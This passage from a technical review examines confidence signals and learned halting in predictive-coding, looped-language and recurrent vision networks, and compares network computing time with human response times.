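The sum contains the squared errors of the downward predictions $g_l$, averaged over the numbers in each layer, and the last term is the cross-entropy at the output. The K-way energy probe uses this energy to measure confidence. For each of the $K$ classes, it sets the output to that class, lets the other layers adjust to lower the energy, and records the final energy $E_k$. The class with the lowest energy is the answer, and the gap between the two lowest energies is the confidence. Because every layer contributes to the energy, the probe seems to draw on more information than the softmax.

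Cacioli argues that it mostly does not:

1. The layers hardly adjust. In the trained network, their values moved by about 0.0002 to 0.002 on average, and the energy fell only from 25.09 to 25.07. The features of the image are therefore almost the same whichever class the probe tries.
2. The class affects the energy mainly through the downward prediction that it produces. The error just below the output measures how far this prediction lies from the image's features.
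3. Training brings the prediction for the right class close to those features. The error for class $k$ thus reflects how badly that class fits the image, which is also what the softmax reflects.
4. The errors in the lower layers vary with the class too, but training gives them no reason to be related to whether the answer is right.

Together these steps give

$$E_k(x) \approx -\log p_k(x) + R_k(x) + C(x)$$

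where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, $R_k$ is the contribution of the lower layers, and $C$ is the same for every class. Subtracting the lowest energy from the second lowest removes $C$ and leaves the softmax's own margin plus a difference between two values of $R$.

Suppose the softmax gives three classes 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Their negative logarithms are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, and the margin is 1.25. If $R$ is 0.3 for the first class, −0.4 for the second and zero for the third, the energies become 0.66, 1.21 and 2.30, and the margin shrinks to 0.55. If $R$ is 0.8 and −0.6 for the first two, the second class has the lowest energy and the answer changes. Unless $R$ happens to favour right answers, the probe should therefore rank answers somewhat worse than the softmax does. Cacioli presents this as an approximation, not a proof that the probe can never do better. Step 3 in particular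 is an assumption about what training achieves.

The experiments used networks of up to 2.1 million parameters, one random seed and the first 1,280 test images of CIFAR-10. There were six conditions. Two of them checked background assumptions, and the other four gave six comparisons of type-2 AUROC:

| Network | Energy probe | Softmax | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 0.766 | 0.871 | 0.105 |
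| Ordinary classifier with downward connections added later | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.009 |
| Trained with noise in the adjustment, tested without | 0.753 | 0.829 | 0.076 |
| The same network, tested with noise | 0.736 | 0.829 | 0.093 |
| Trained on an average over noisy adjustments, tested without noise | 0.754 | 0.831 | 0.077 |
| The same network, tested with noise | 0.747 | 0.831 | 0.084 |

The probe scored below the softmax every time. More training did not close the gap, which varied between 0.066 and 0.155 across five checkpoints of the standard network. With ten times as much noise during testing, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.57.

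With 1,280 images, an AUROC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the gap of 0.009 could be chance, but the other gaps are too large for that. It is unknown how much the gaps would vary with another seed. The two readouts also gave different answers. In the standard network, the probe was right 69.9% of the time and the softmax 78.2%. If each AUROC refers to that readout's own answers, as the separate accuracies suggest, the probe's lower accuracy may explain part of its lower AUROC. Consistent with this, the smallest AUROC gap occurred where the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 71.1% and 71.2%. None of the comparisons combined the two signals, so the energy might still add a little to the softmax even though it is worse alone.

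The argument covers a narrow class of networks. It does not apply if the layers move substantially while they adjust, if the energy has no cross-entropy term, or if skip connections or attention let information bypass the chain of downward predictions. It also does not cover predictive coding networks that generate their inputs as well as classify them, or tasks without a fixed list of classes to try.

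Circular predictive coding networks fall outside it for the first of these reasons. Their last hidden layer feeds back into the first, so they can reach their final state only through the adjustment, not in a single forward pass. But their energy cannot indicate confidence when the network settles without a class imposed on its output, because every layer then matches its prediction exactly and the energy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Only energies measured with a class imposed could differ between answers.

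The argument also doesn't apply to Energy-Based Reasoners, because they use attention and their states move a long way as the energy decreases. Their energy might therefore contain information that the output probabilities lack. Chen and colleagues compared the energy with the slope and the residual, but not with the probability that the network gives its own answer.

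## Learned halting and looped language models

A looped network can also learn when to stop. A halting gate is a small trained output that converts the state after each iteration into a probability of stopping there. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's gate is trained to predict whether the current answer is right. Looped language models use an older kind of gate trained on the prediction loss, so its output is less directly related to correctness.

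### From Adaptive Computation Time to Ouro

In 2016, Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), which lets a recurrent network repeat its computation on one element of a sequence before moving to the next. After each repetition, a halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the running total reaches a threshold just below 1. Outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give totals of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, so the network would stop at the third step. Training adds a penalty for each step, called the ponder cost, to the prediction loss to discourage the network from always running to its step limit.

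In PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, each output $\lambda_t$ is the probability of stopping at iteration $t$ if the network has not stopped before. The share of exits at iteration $t$ is therefore

$$q_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

and the last iteration takes whatever remains. With the same three outputs and a limit of four iterations, the distribution is as follows:

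| Iteration | Stopping probability | Chance of getting this far | Exit share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 4 | – | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, gave their Ouro models a gate of this kind. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, apply their whole stack of layers up to four times, and can predict the next token after each pass. Ouro exits at the first iteration where the cumulative share reaches a threshold. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 leads to an exit at iteration 2, and a threshold of 0.9 to an exit at iteration 3. The number of iterations therefore depends on both the input and the threshold, which the user chooses after training.

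In the first stage of training, the gate and the language model learn together from the loss

$$L = \sum_t q_t\, \ell_t + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \pi)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss at iteration $t$. The exit shares serve as weights, so in the example an error at iteration 2 counts five times as much as one at iteration 4. The second term, with strength $\beta$, keeps the shares close to a preset distribution $\pi$, the prior. PonderNet's prior favours early exits, while Ouro's gives every iteration the same share. Without this term, Zhu and colleagues explain, the gate tends to collapse. Later iterations usually have lower losses, so the gate gives them more weight. The extra weight lowers their losses further, until the last iteration has all of it.

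### What the gate learns

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much the latest iteration had lowered the loss, $I_t = \max(0,\, \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t)$, and set a target for the probability of continuing:

$$w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The target probability of continuing is 0.90 if the latest iteration lowered the loss by 0.05, and 0.44 if it brought no improvement.

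This formula has a built-in delay. If iteration 2 completes the answer, the target there is still to continue, because that iteration helped. The target favours stopping only at iteration 3, and even then the target probability of stopping is at most 0.56.

Because its target doesn't measure uncertainty, the gate is closer to estimating the gain from continuing than the chance of being right, like the critic in Reinforced Iterative Classification. If the next token is a digit in a random serial number, the loss stays high at every iteration, and the target favours stopping as much as it does for a word the model predicted perfectly on the first pass. ACT's ponder cost creates the same incentive.

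### Stopping without a gate

Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, decides when to stop without a gate, by comparing its predictions for the next token at successive iterations. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), it stops when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them falls below 0.0005. For example, if the probabilities of two possible words moved from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.62, 0.38), the divergence would be 0.0008 and the model would continue. If they moved only to (0.61, 0.39), the divergence would be 0.0002 and the model would stop with a confidence of only 0.61. The model can stop while still uncertain because the rule measures only how much the prediction changes.

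Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, proposed a rule based on the state instead. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in state at step $k$, their signal is

$$a_k = \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1} \rVert$$

and the model stops when $a_k$ is below a threshold twice in a row. This is a second-order rule because it measures how much the change itself is changing. In their small language model, steps shrank quickly within 5 to 10 iterations but kept turning, so the state moved in a spiral. They argue that a rule based on step size alone can misjudge such a path, because the steps may level off at a small size while their direction still changes.

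Raising the threshold of the second-order rule from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and left the prediction loss almost unchanged. With the step-size rule, the loss rose once the threshold passed 0.001. The KL rule preserved quality but was slower, because it computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every iteration.

It is less clear that the second-order signal itself produced the advantage. The cosine between successive steps was about 0.5 to 0.65. For two steps of equal length, this makes $a_k$ 0.84 to 1 times the step length, so it contains much the same information as the step size. The requirement of two low values in a row may account for part of the difference. The rule would also stop while the state is still moving if it moves in a straight line at constant speed, because $a_k$ is then 0. Pappone and colleagues tested only one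 model.

Zhu and colleagues compared their gate with an untrained step-size rule on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. At fixed depths of one to four iterations, Ouro-1.4B scored 41%, 60%, 67% and 67%, so most questions needed fewer than four. The fully trained gate was the most accurate method at every average depth. At an average of 2.5 iterations it scored 66%, compared with about 64% before its second stage of training. The step-size rule came within one or two points of the fully trained gate at moderate depths.

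### How a gate can spoil the states it reads

Training weights the loss at each iteration by that iteration's exit share, so the gate influences the states from which it later selects. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested whether this influence harms the network. Their main task, MANO, uses arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations on the integers modulo 23. A small looped network had up to six iterations to evaluate each expression.

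Some of the networks were trained jointly with a gate, which was either a single linear layer or a small two-layer network. Others were trained with fixed weights on the losses, either equal or tilted towards early iterations (0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17). Fixed weights are the limiting case of the joint loss in which $\beta$ is so large that the exit shares can't depart from the prior. The networks trained with fixed weights learn no stopping rule, so Popescu and colleagues stopped them when the gap between the two highest logits passed a threshold.

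The table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach each level of accuracy, over three training runs. For the gated networks, it uses the best-performing value of $\beta$.

| Weights or prior | Stopping rule | For 95% | For 98% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Logit gap, no gate | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Equal | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Equal | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
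| Tilted to early iterations | Logit gap, no gate | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Tilted to early iterations | Linear gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Tilted to early iterations | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

Either a weak gate or poor states could explain these results. To find out which, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the states from fixed-weight training, though simple confidence rules remained competitive. They did no better than the original gate on the states from joint training, which suggests that the states were the main problem. One gated network was right only 76% of the time even after all six iterations, while a comparable network from fixed-weight training reached 100%.

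The gates had still learned something about difficulty, since longer expressions had a larger exit share at later iterations, but exiting later is useful only if the answer at that iteration is good.

Popescu and colleagues couldn't retrain Ouro, so they compared its gate with untrained rules on the existing states, using two model sizes and six benchmarks. For each of the 12 combinations, they chose the best untrained rule on validation data. On new questions, the untrained rule was more accurate and faster in three combinations. On HellaSwag, for example, it raised Ouro-1.4B's accuracy from 72.8% to 72.9% and cut the average depth from 3.94 to 3.13 iterations. The gate was at least as accurate and faster in three others. In the remaining six, one method was more accurate and the other faster. The gate therefore has no clear advantage on these benchmarks, but neither does any single untrained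 rule, because the best one varied.

### A winner that depends on the selection rule

A comparison like this reduces each method to one threshold, and Pagadala asked whether how that threshold is chosen could determine which method wins. The main test used Ouro-1.4B with its parameters frozen. Pagadala registered the analysis in advance and ran it once, on a sealed set of 8,517 multiple-choice questions. The model made one stopping decision per question. The main comparison used 4,750 of the questions, from three benchmarks.

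Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a trained probe, a logistic regression that predicts whether the current answer will stay the same at all later iterations. The probe's inputs include the model's confidence, its entropy and the gate's cumulative share. For each benchmark, Pagadala used development data to find the setting that saved the most iterations without lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. The lenient version of this rule applied the limit only to the measured loss of accuracy. The strict version also applied it to a statistical upper bound on that loss, obtained by resampling the questions.

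| Selection rule | Iterations saved by the probe | Iterations saved by the gate | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 33.7% | 35.9% | −2.2 (−2.6 to −1.8) |
| Strict (main test) | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 (+4.9 to +5.7) |

The gate won under the lenient rule and the probe under the strict one, but neither result shows which signal is better at equal accuracy. Under the lenient rule, five of the six settings lost more than one point of accuracy on the test questions, and the gate's lead came from a single benchmark, OpenBookQA, where it lost 1.57 points. Under the strict rule, every setting stayed within the limit, but the probe lost 0.39 points on average and the gate only 0.08, so the gate used less of the loss the limit allowed.

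The reversal may have occurred because the strict rule penalises answers that change in either direction. Suppose two methods each lose a net five answers out of 1,000, or 0.5 points. The first turns five right answers wrong, while the second turns 35 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. The upper bounds on their losses are about 0.9 and 1.8 points, so only the first passes. On the development data, at a saving of 20%, the probe changed the correctness of 1.3 answers per hundred and the gate 3.3. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference came mainly from one benchmark.

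The probe did not clearly beat an untrained rule either. Stopping based on the KL divergence between successive answers saved 23.8% of iterations under the strict rule, almost the same as the probe. Rules based on confidence, entropy or the margin saved only 17% to 18%, so the change between answers was more useful for deciding when to stop than confidence in the latest one. However, in an earlier cross-validated estimate, the KL rule had saved only 20.7% and the probe 25.8%. The chosen KL thresholds also ranged from 0.00027 to 0.037 across the three benchmarks, so a fixed limit like Huginn's would not have suited them all.

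Pagadala tested each method at a single setting on two benchmarks not used in development. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, the probe lost 0.71 points. On Social IQa, which tests understanding of social situations, it stopped at iteration 2 on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%, more than three times the permitted loss. The gate lost no accuracy on Social IQa, but it saved less than 3% of iterations. The probe's result shows that a method can meet a loss limit during development and exceed it later, though one failure doesn't show that probes are generally unreliable on new data. Pagadala's strict rule is a heuristic and lacks the guarantees of formal risk control.

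All these savings depend on the model actually stopping. Ouro's released code runs all four iterations and then selects which one to use, so it saves no computation. Popescu and colleagues estimate that Ouro-1.4B would run 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast if the gate stopped it early.

### Early answers and late gates

A looped language model can stop iterating at a different point for each token it generates. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tracked tokens through the iterations of eight models. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo use input injection, while Ouro and LoopUS do not.

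The decision iteration in the table is a token's prediction depth, counted in iterations. The gate column gives the average iteration from which the stopping probability stays above 0.5. The last two columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) at the first and last iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues measured ECE on the prompt tokens, where the correct next token is known.

| Model | Iterations run | Answer tokens fixed at iteration 1, on mathematics problems | Average decision iteration | Gate above 0.5 | ECE, first | ECE, last |
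|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 82% | 1.8 | 5.9 | 0.181 | 0.087 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 83% | 1.8 | 5.6 | 0.132 | 0.181 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.164 | 0.080 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 90% | 1.5 | 4.7 | 0.136 | 0.213 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 34% | 2.1 | 18.7 | 0.375 | 0.096 |
| Parcae | 8 | 90% | – | no gate | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | – | no gate | 0.086 | 0.083 |
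| Huginn | 16 | 42% | – | no gate | 0.117 | 0.079 |

Most models fixed most of their tokens at the first iteration, and LoopUS did so at the second. Only Huginn fixed them gradually, taking 8 to 11 iterations to reach 90%. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top token was fixed, so most of the later computation changed the model's confidence rather than its choice of token.

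The gates lag far behind these decisions, but the measurement exaggerates the delay. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six iterations although it was trained with four, so the gate often first passed 0.5 at depths not used in training. They also applied the 0.5 threshold to each iteration's stopping probability, whereas Ouro's rule uses the cumulative stopping probability. If the stopping probability is 0.4 at every iteration, it never passes 0.5, but the cumulative probability does at iteration 2. The delay built into the second-stage training target also contributes to the lag.

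A model may still need the later iterations even when it decides early. Olszowiec and colleagues read the early predictions from full runs, so all the preceding text came from the model at full depth. When Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at fixed depths on olympiad problems, it solved 19% with one iteration, 69% with two, 76% with four and 39% with eight. As with Kaplan's arithmetic problems, the few tokens that still change can determine whether the answer is right. Pagadala cites an engineering test in which Ouro-1.4B's gate lowered accuracy on arithmetic word problems by 7.35 points while using about 55% of the iterations.

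Here too, a fixed answer was different from a settled state. Olszowiec and colleagues count a state as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as long as its first. By this standard, Ouro-1.4B settled on only 10% to 19% of tokens, although it had chosen most tokens at the start. Huginn settled on at least 98%, yet its top token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times on average along the way.

More iterations improved calibration in base Ouro, LoopUS and Huginn, but worsened it in the two Thinking models, which had extra training on written reasoning. Over the loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's predictions changed from right to wrong on 9.1% of prompt tokens and from wrong to right on 7.0%, a case of overthinking. Running the model for two iterations beyond its training depth can't fully explain the worse calibration, because on two sets of mathematics problems its calibration was best at iteration 1.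 But this test measures how well a model predicts the wording of a question, and in the olympiad results Thinking models solved problems far better with several iterations. The finding shows that confidence doesn't always become more trustworthy as a loop continues, but it isn't evidence that the final answers are worse.

### Depth and difficulty

Olszowiec and colleagues found that problem difficulty barely affected how these models used their iterations, much as Krishna and colleagues found for very hard Sudokus. In every model, the number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. The point at which Ouro-1.4B's gate was most likely to stop came only 0.08 iterations later. The one clear exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew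 from one digit to three.

But these levels rate whole problems, and even a hard solution contains many easy tokens. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) therefore used tasks whose difficulty they could set. They built two versions of a looped network called ANIRA. ANIRA-E chooses the number of iterations for each token before the loop begins. ANIRA-O has a gate and stops when the cumulative share reaches 0.5. They penalised depth during training but gave the networks no information about difficulty.

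Both versions learned to use more iterations on harder inputs. Accuracy was 94.3% on MANO with up to 16 operations and 100% on a task that required listing everything a given node in a graph depends on. The MANO result shows that training a gate jointly with the network need not ruin the network's states. Moosa and colleagues applied the loss at a single exit, drawn at random from the gate's distribution, instead of averaging over all exits, and allowed up to 14 iterations. Their setup differs from that of Popescu and colleagues in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

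On the graph task, ANIRA-E's depth depended mainly on how many links a node had, which is visible before any computation. ANIRA-O's depth also depended on the progress of the search through the graph, such as how deep it had gone. A gate that operates during the loop can thus respond to the computation itself.

On 23 algorithmic tasks such as sorting and string matching, the network generally used more depth for larger inputs. But its accuracy fell sharply on input sizes missing from the training data, even those between sizes it had seen.

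With questions in ordinary language, the link between depth and difficulty disappeared. Moosa and colleagues added both mechanisms to an existing looped language model with a limit of eight iterations and tested it on school mathematics problems, some with extra clauses that make them harder:

| Questions | ANIRA-E: accuracy | ANIRA-E: average depth | ANIRA-O: accuracy | ANIRA-O: average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
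| Original | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One clause added | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two clauses added | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Accuracy fell by seven eighths while average depth barely changed, so average depth was useless as a warning that a set of questions was too hard for the model. Depth might still be informative at a few decisive tokens, because the average covers all answer tokens.

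### Teaching a gate when more depth helps

*RecurTrace* offers the best evidence that a gate can learn to spend iterations where they matter. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, took an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters, froze it, and made three of its middle layers repeat. They added a memory of earlier iterations and a halting head, whose target looks ahead instead of back:

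$$y_t = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \min_{t' > t} \ell_{t'} < \ell_t - \delta, \;\text{ otherwise } 0$$

The head learns to continue if any later iteration would lower the loss by more than a margin $\delta$, even if the next iteration would not.

They compared stopping rules on the same looped network, using 2,400 mathematics questions and three training runs:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average iterations |
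|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Always 2 | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Always 8 | 53.6% | 8.00 |
| Always 16 | 47.5% | 16.00 |
| ACT or PonderNet training | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Confidence threshold | 53.0% | 4.15 |
| Margin threshold | 54.1% | 5.63 |
| *RecurTrace* head, at least 2 | 56.9% | 2.04 |

ACT and PonderNet collapsed to a single iteration, the opposite of the collapse Zhu and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pressure both methods put on the network to stop early, when few inputs benefit from more depth. The confidence and margin thresholds stopped too late and ran iterations that did not help.

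The head answered 53 more questions correctly than a fixed depth of two. Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test to check that this wasn't chance. The test uses only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, and measures whether they favour one method more than coin tosses would. The result was significant in every training run ($p < 0.001$).

The head did not prevent the collapse by itself, since without the minimum of two iterations it also mostly stopped after one. With the minimum, it averaged 2.04 iterations, so at most about 100 questions ran longer than two. A net gain of 53 from so few questions suggests that the head picked out inputs that more computation would fix, which is a narrower ability than recognising errors. Using the right answers to choose the best depth for each question would have reached 61.0%, so the head captured about a third of the possible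 gain over a fixed depth of two.

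## Network computing time and human response time

The halting gates of looped language models mostly failed to give harder questions more iterations. People, by contrast, spend longer on hard questions and are less confident in answers that took them longer. Several research groups have therefore tested whether the number of steps a vision network takes on an image matches the time people take on it.

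### Slowness as a cue

The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people infer how good an answer is from cues, such as how easily it came to mind, and cannot inspect its quality directly. This usually works because answers that come easily are usually right, but anything else that makes an answer come quickly can also raise confidence.

In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, a 2016 study, people judged which way a pattern was moving and how sure they were. Stronger motion made their decisions faster, more accurate and more confident. An earlier study by Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues found that people use elapsed time as a cue to difficulty when they judge how confident to be, according to Medical Xpress' *Certainty in our choices often a matter of time, study finds* (2014).

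A standard model of decisions shows when this makes sense. Evidence for "left" or "right" arrives in noisy pieces, and the observer adds it up until the total reaches $+B$ or $-B$. If the evidence favours the right answer by $\mu$ per second on average, with a variance of 1 per second, the chance of being right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu B}}$$

Time does not appear in the formula, so if every trial is equally hard, a slow answer is as likely to be right as a fast one. Now suppose that $B = 1$ and the trials are a mixture of easy ones ($\mu = 1.5$), which are answered correctly 95% of the time, and hard ones ($\mu = 0.25$), which are answered correctly 62% of the time. If 80% of the fast answers and 20% of the slow ones come from easy trials, the fast answers are right 89% of the time and the slow ones 69%. Elapsed time therefore helps predict whether an answer is right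 when difficulty varies and the observer doesn't already know how hard the trial is. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* explains that, in general, the accumulated evidence and the elapsed time together determine the probability of being right.

The same reasoning applies to a network that stops when its confidence reaches a fixed threshold. Its confidence is similar on all the inputs where it stops this way, so the number of steps could add information about errors.

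### Recurrent networks with an entropy threshold

Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, trained image classifiers whose layers also receive their own earlier activity. Each network computes class probabilities at every step and averages them over all steps so far. It stops when the entropy of this average falls below a threshold, and the number of steps taken is its response time.

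On ImageNet, the recurrent network reached 64.4% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the best one-pass network with a similar number of parameters. When its threshold was set so that its average computation matched that of a one-pass network, their accuracies differed by at most 0.7 points, so the recurrent network's higher accuracy came from running longer.

At one such threshold, the network stopped quickly on about half the images and was highly accurate on them, but less accurate on images that took longer. Computing time was therefore related to errors even though every image had the same threshold. This does not quite prove that computing time helps predict errors once the final entropy is known. On an easy image, a single step can take the entropy far below the threshold, so the fast answers may also have had lower entropy when the network stopped.

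To compare the networks with people, Spoerer and colleagues timed 20 volunteers as they sorted 96 photographs into animate and inanimate objects. They gave each network eight readouts for this task, trained on other images. They then chose the entropy threshold at which the network's times correlated most highly with human times, and tested it only on images and people they had not used to choose it.

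The recurrent network trained on ecoset, an image collection meant to resemble everyday experience more closely than ImageNet does, predicted human response times better than any of the one-pass networks. One of those was an unrolled copy of the recurrent network, with the same sequence of computations but separate parameters for each step. This copy is in effect an early-exit network, with 213 million parameters compared with the recurrent network's 29 million. It classified images more accurately but predicted human response times less well. Reusing the same connections may therefore matter for matching human timing.

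Two other results weaken the case. Every network predicted a person's response times less well than the average of other people's times did. No trained one-pass network did significantly better than a recurrent network with random, untrained connections, so some of the match must come from simple properties of the images, or from the fitted readouts and threshold, rather than from what the network had learned about objects.

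### Uncertainty added up over time

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, avoid the fitted threshold. They let a recurrent network run for its full length and measure its uncertainty, $\epsilon(t)$, throughout. Their metric is the area under this curve:

$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\, dt$$

The uncertainty comes from evidential learning, which trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. The standard version gives each of $K$ classes a number $\alpha_k$ that starts at 1 and grows with the evidence for that class, and the uncertainty is $K / \sum_k \alpha_k$. With two classes, values of 1 and 1 give an uncertainty of 1, while values of 9 and 1 give 0.2. Training also includes a penalty that pushes the network's state towards a stable end point.

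Suppose the uncertainty over four steps is 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on one image and 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on another. The areas are 1.6 and 2.6, although the network ends equally certain about both. But an image on which uncertainty stays at 0.65 throughout also has an area of 2.6, so a large area can mean either that the network took a long time to become certain or that it never did. Goetschalckx and colleagues found that the network never became certain about some of the images with the largest areas, and they consider these images ambiguous.

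They trained a separate network for each of four tasks, without using any human response times:

| Task | Accuracy on new images | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98% | 0.31 |
| Will a falling ball land in the left or right basket? | 84% | 0.31 |
| Does a path connect two points in a maze? | 99% | not measured |
| Is a scene natural or man-made? | 83% | 0.19 |

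A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in human times, and 0.19 for less than a twentieth. The agreement was more detailed in the dot task, where both people and the network were slower when the route between the dots inside the object was harder, for example because it passed through a narrow part. The network's activity started at the dots and gradually filled the object, much as psychologists think attention spreads in people.

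In the mazes, the area correlated at 0.84 with path length but only 0.39 with straight-line distance. People also take longer on longer paths. The network solved nearly all the mazes, so a large area mostly meant a long path and was not a sign of error. Settling time had the same weakness in the looped transformers of Zhang and colleagues. T-junctions also slow people down but had no detectable effect on the network. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the network can explore many branches at once.

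### Accuracy at a deadline

Longer computation should also make answers more accurate, in networks as in people. Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, measured how accuracy grows with time by controlling when people responded. In their experiment, 148 observers sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, clicking the answer at a beep 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Some pictures were in colour or grey, and others had added noise or blur. Without the beep, people's slow answers would come mostly from hard pictures, which would hide the benefit of extra time.

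Subramanian and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same categories and recorded each one's answer at five successive points. The four were a recurrent network like that of Spoerer and colleagues, the early-exit networks MSDNet and SCAN, and the cascaded network of Iuzzolino and colleagues.

The cascaded network matched people most closely. Its accuracy rose gradually over a wide range, and it was the only kind whose pattern of accuracy across categories and times correlated above 0.5 with the human pattern. MSDNet's accuracy hardly changed after its first exit. The recurrent network matched people worst overall. All the networks performed poorly on degraded pictures. In its worst case, the cascaded network's best accuracy was only about 20% of what people achieved without time pressure, while people under time pressure always reached at least 40% at their best.

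The cascaded network's advantage probably comes from its training loss, which allows more error in early answers and so encourages gradual improvement. None of the other networks had such a loss. Parallel processing is a less likely explanation, because a version of the cascaded network without it did about as well.

The recurrent network's poor result doesn't contradict the findings of Spoerer and colleagues, who measured which images take longer when the network controls when it stops. In the benchmark, a beep signals when people must respond, and the experimenter sets when the network stops. A network could improve with more time as people do and still have no signal that its current answer is wrong.

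### A price on computing time

In the networks of Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, training itself determines how many channels, layers and steps the network relies on, because each has a price in the loss. The network runs for five steps and, for each image, assigns a weight $w_t$ to the class probabilities at step $t$. The final answer is the weighted average, and the time used is

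$$\text{time used} = \sum_{t=1}^{5} w_t\, t$$

If the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the time used is 3. The network doesn't stop at step 3, so the measure describes how much the answer relies on later steps. At the same average time, networks that chose the weights separately for each image were more accurate than those with fixed weights.

Butkus and colleagues averaged the time used over 100 trained networks and compared it with human response times for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. About 50 people had classified each image. The correlations are between ranks:

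| Images included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.299 |
| Median human time below 3 seconds | 9,912 | 0.293 |
| Below 2 seconds | 9,211 | 0.249 |
| Below 1.5 seconds | 5,993 | 0.150 |
| Below 1.2 seconds | 110 | −0.044 |
| Everyone chose the same label | 3,565 | 0.213 |

Removing images with response times above 3 seconds hardly changes the correlation, so a few very slow images do not explain it. The correlation halves when only the fastest 60% of images remain. Some decrease is expected because the remaining response times cover a narrower range, but the lower correlation also means that the networks' computing times account for very little of the variation in response time among images that people recognise quickly. The 110 fastest images are too few for a reliable estimate.

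The correlation was 0.258 after controlling for how much people disagreed about each image, and it remained positive on the images where everyone agreed, so image ambiguity alone does not explain it.

Human response times also include the time people took to find the right label among ten arranged around the image and click on it, which Butkus and colleagues estimate was on the order of a second. Most responses took between one and two seconds in total. A delay that is the same for every image leaves the correlation unchanged, but variation in the delay usually weakens it. If half the variance in human times came from unrelated searching and clicking, a true correlation of 0.42 would appear as 0.30. The low correlations in these studies may therefore understate the similarity between networks and people. They could also overstate it if some images slow the search for a label and slow the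 network for a different reason.

Butkus and colleagues also measured how the networks respond when their accuracy falls. They covered part of each image with a grey square, which the networks had never seen in training. With 20% of the image covered, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.7%, but the average time used rose only from 2.73 to 2.87 steps. The increase was in the right direction but far too small to warn a user that the error rate had more than doubled.

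### RTNet

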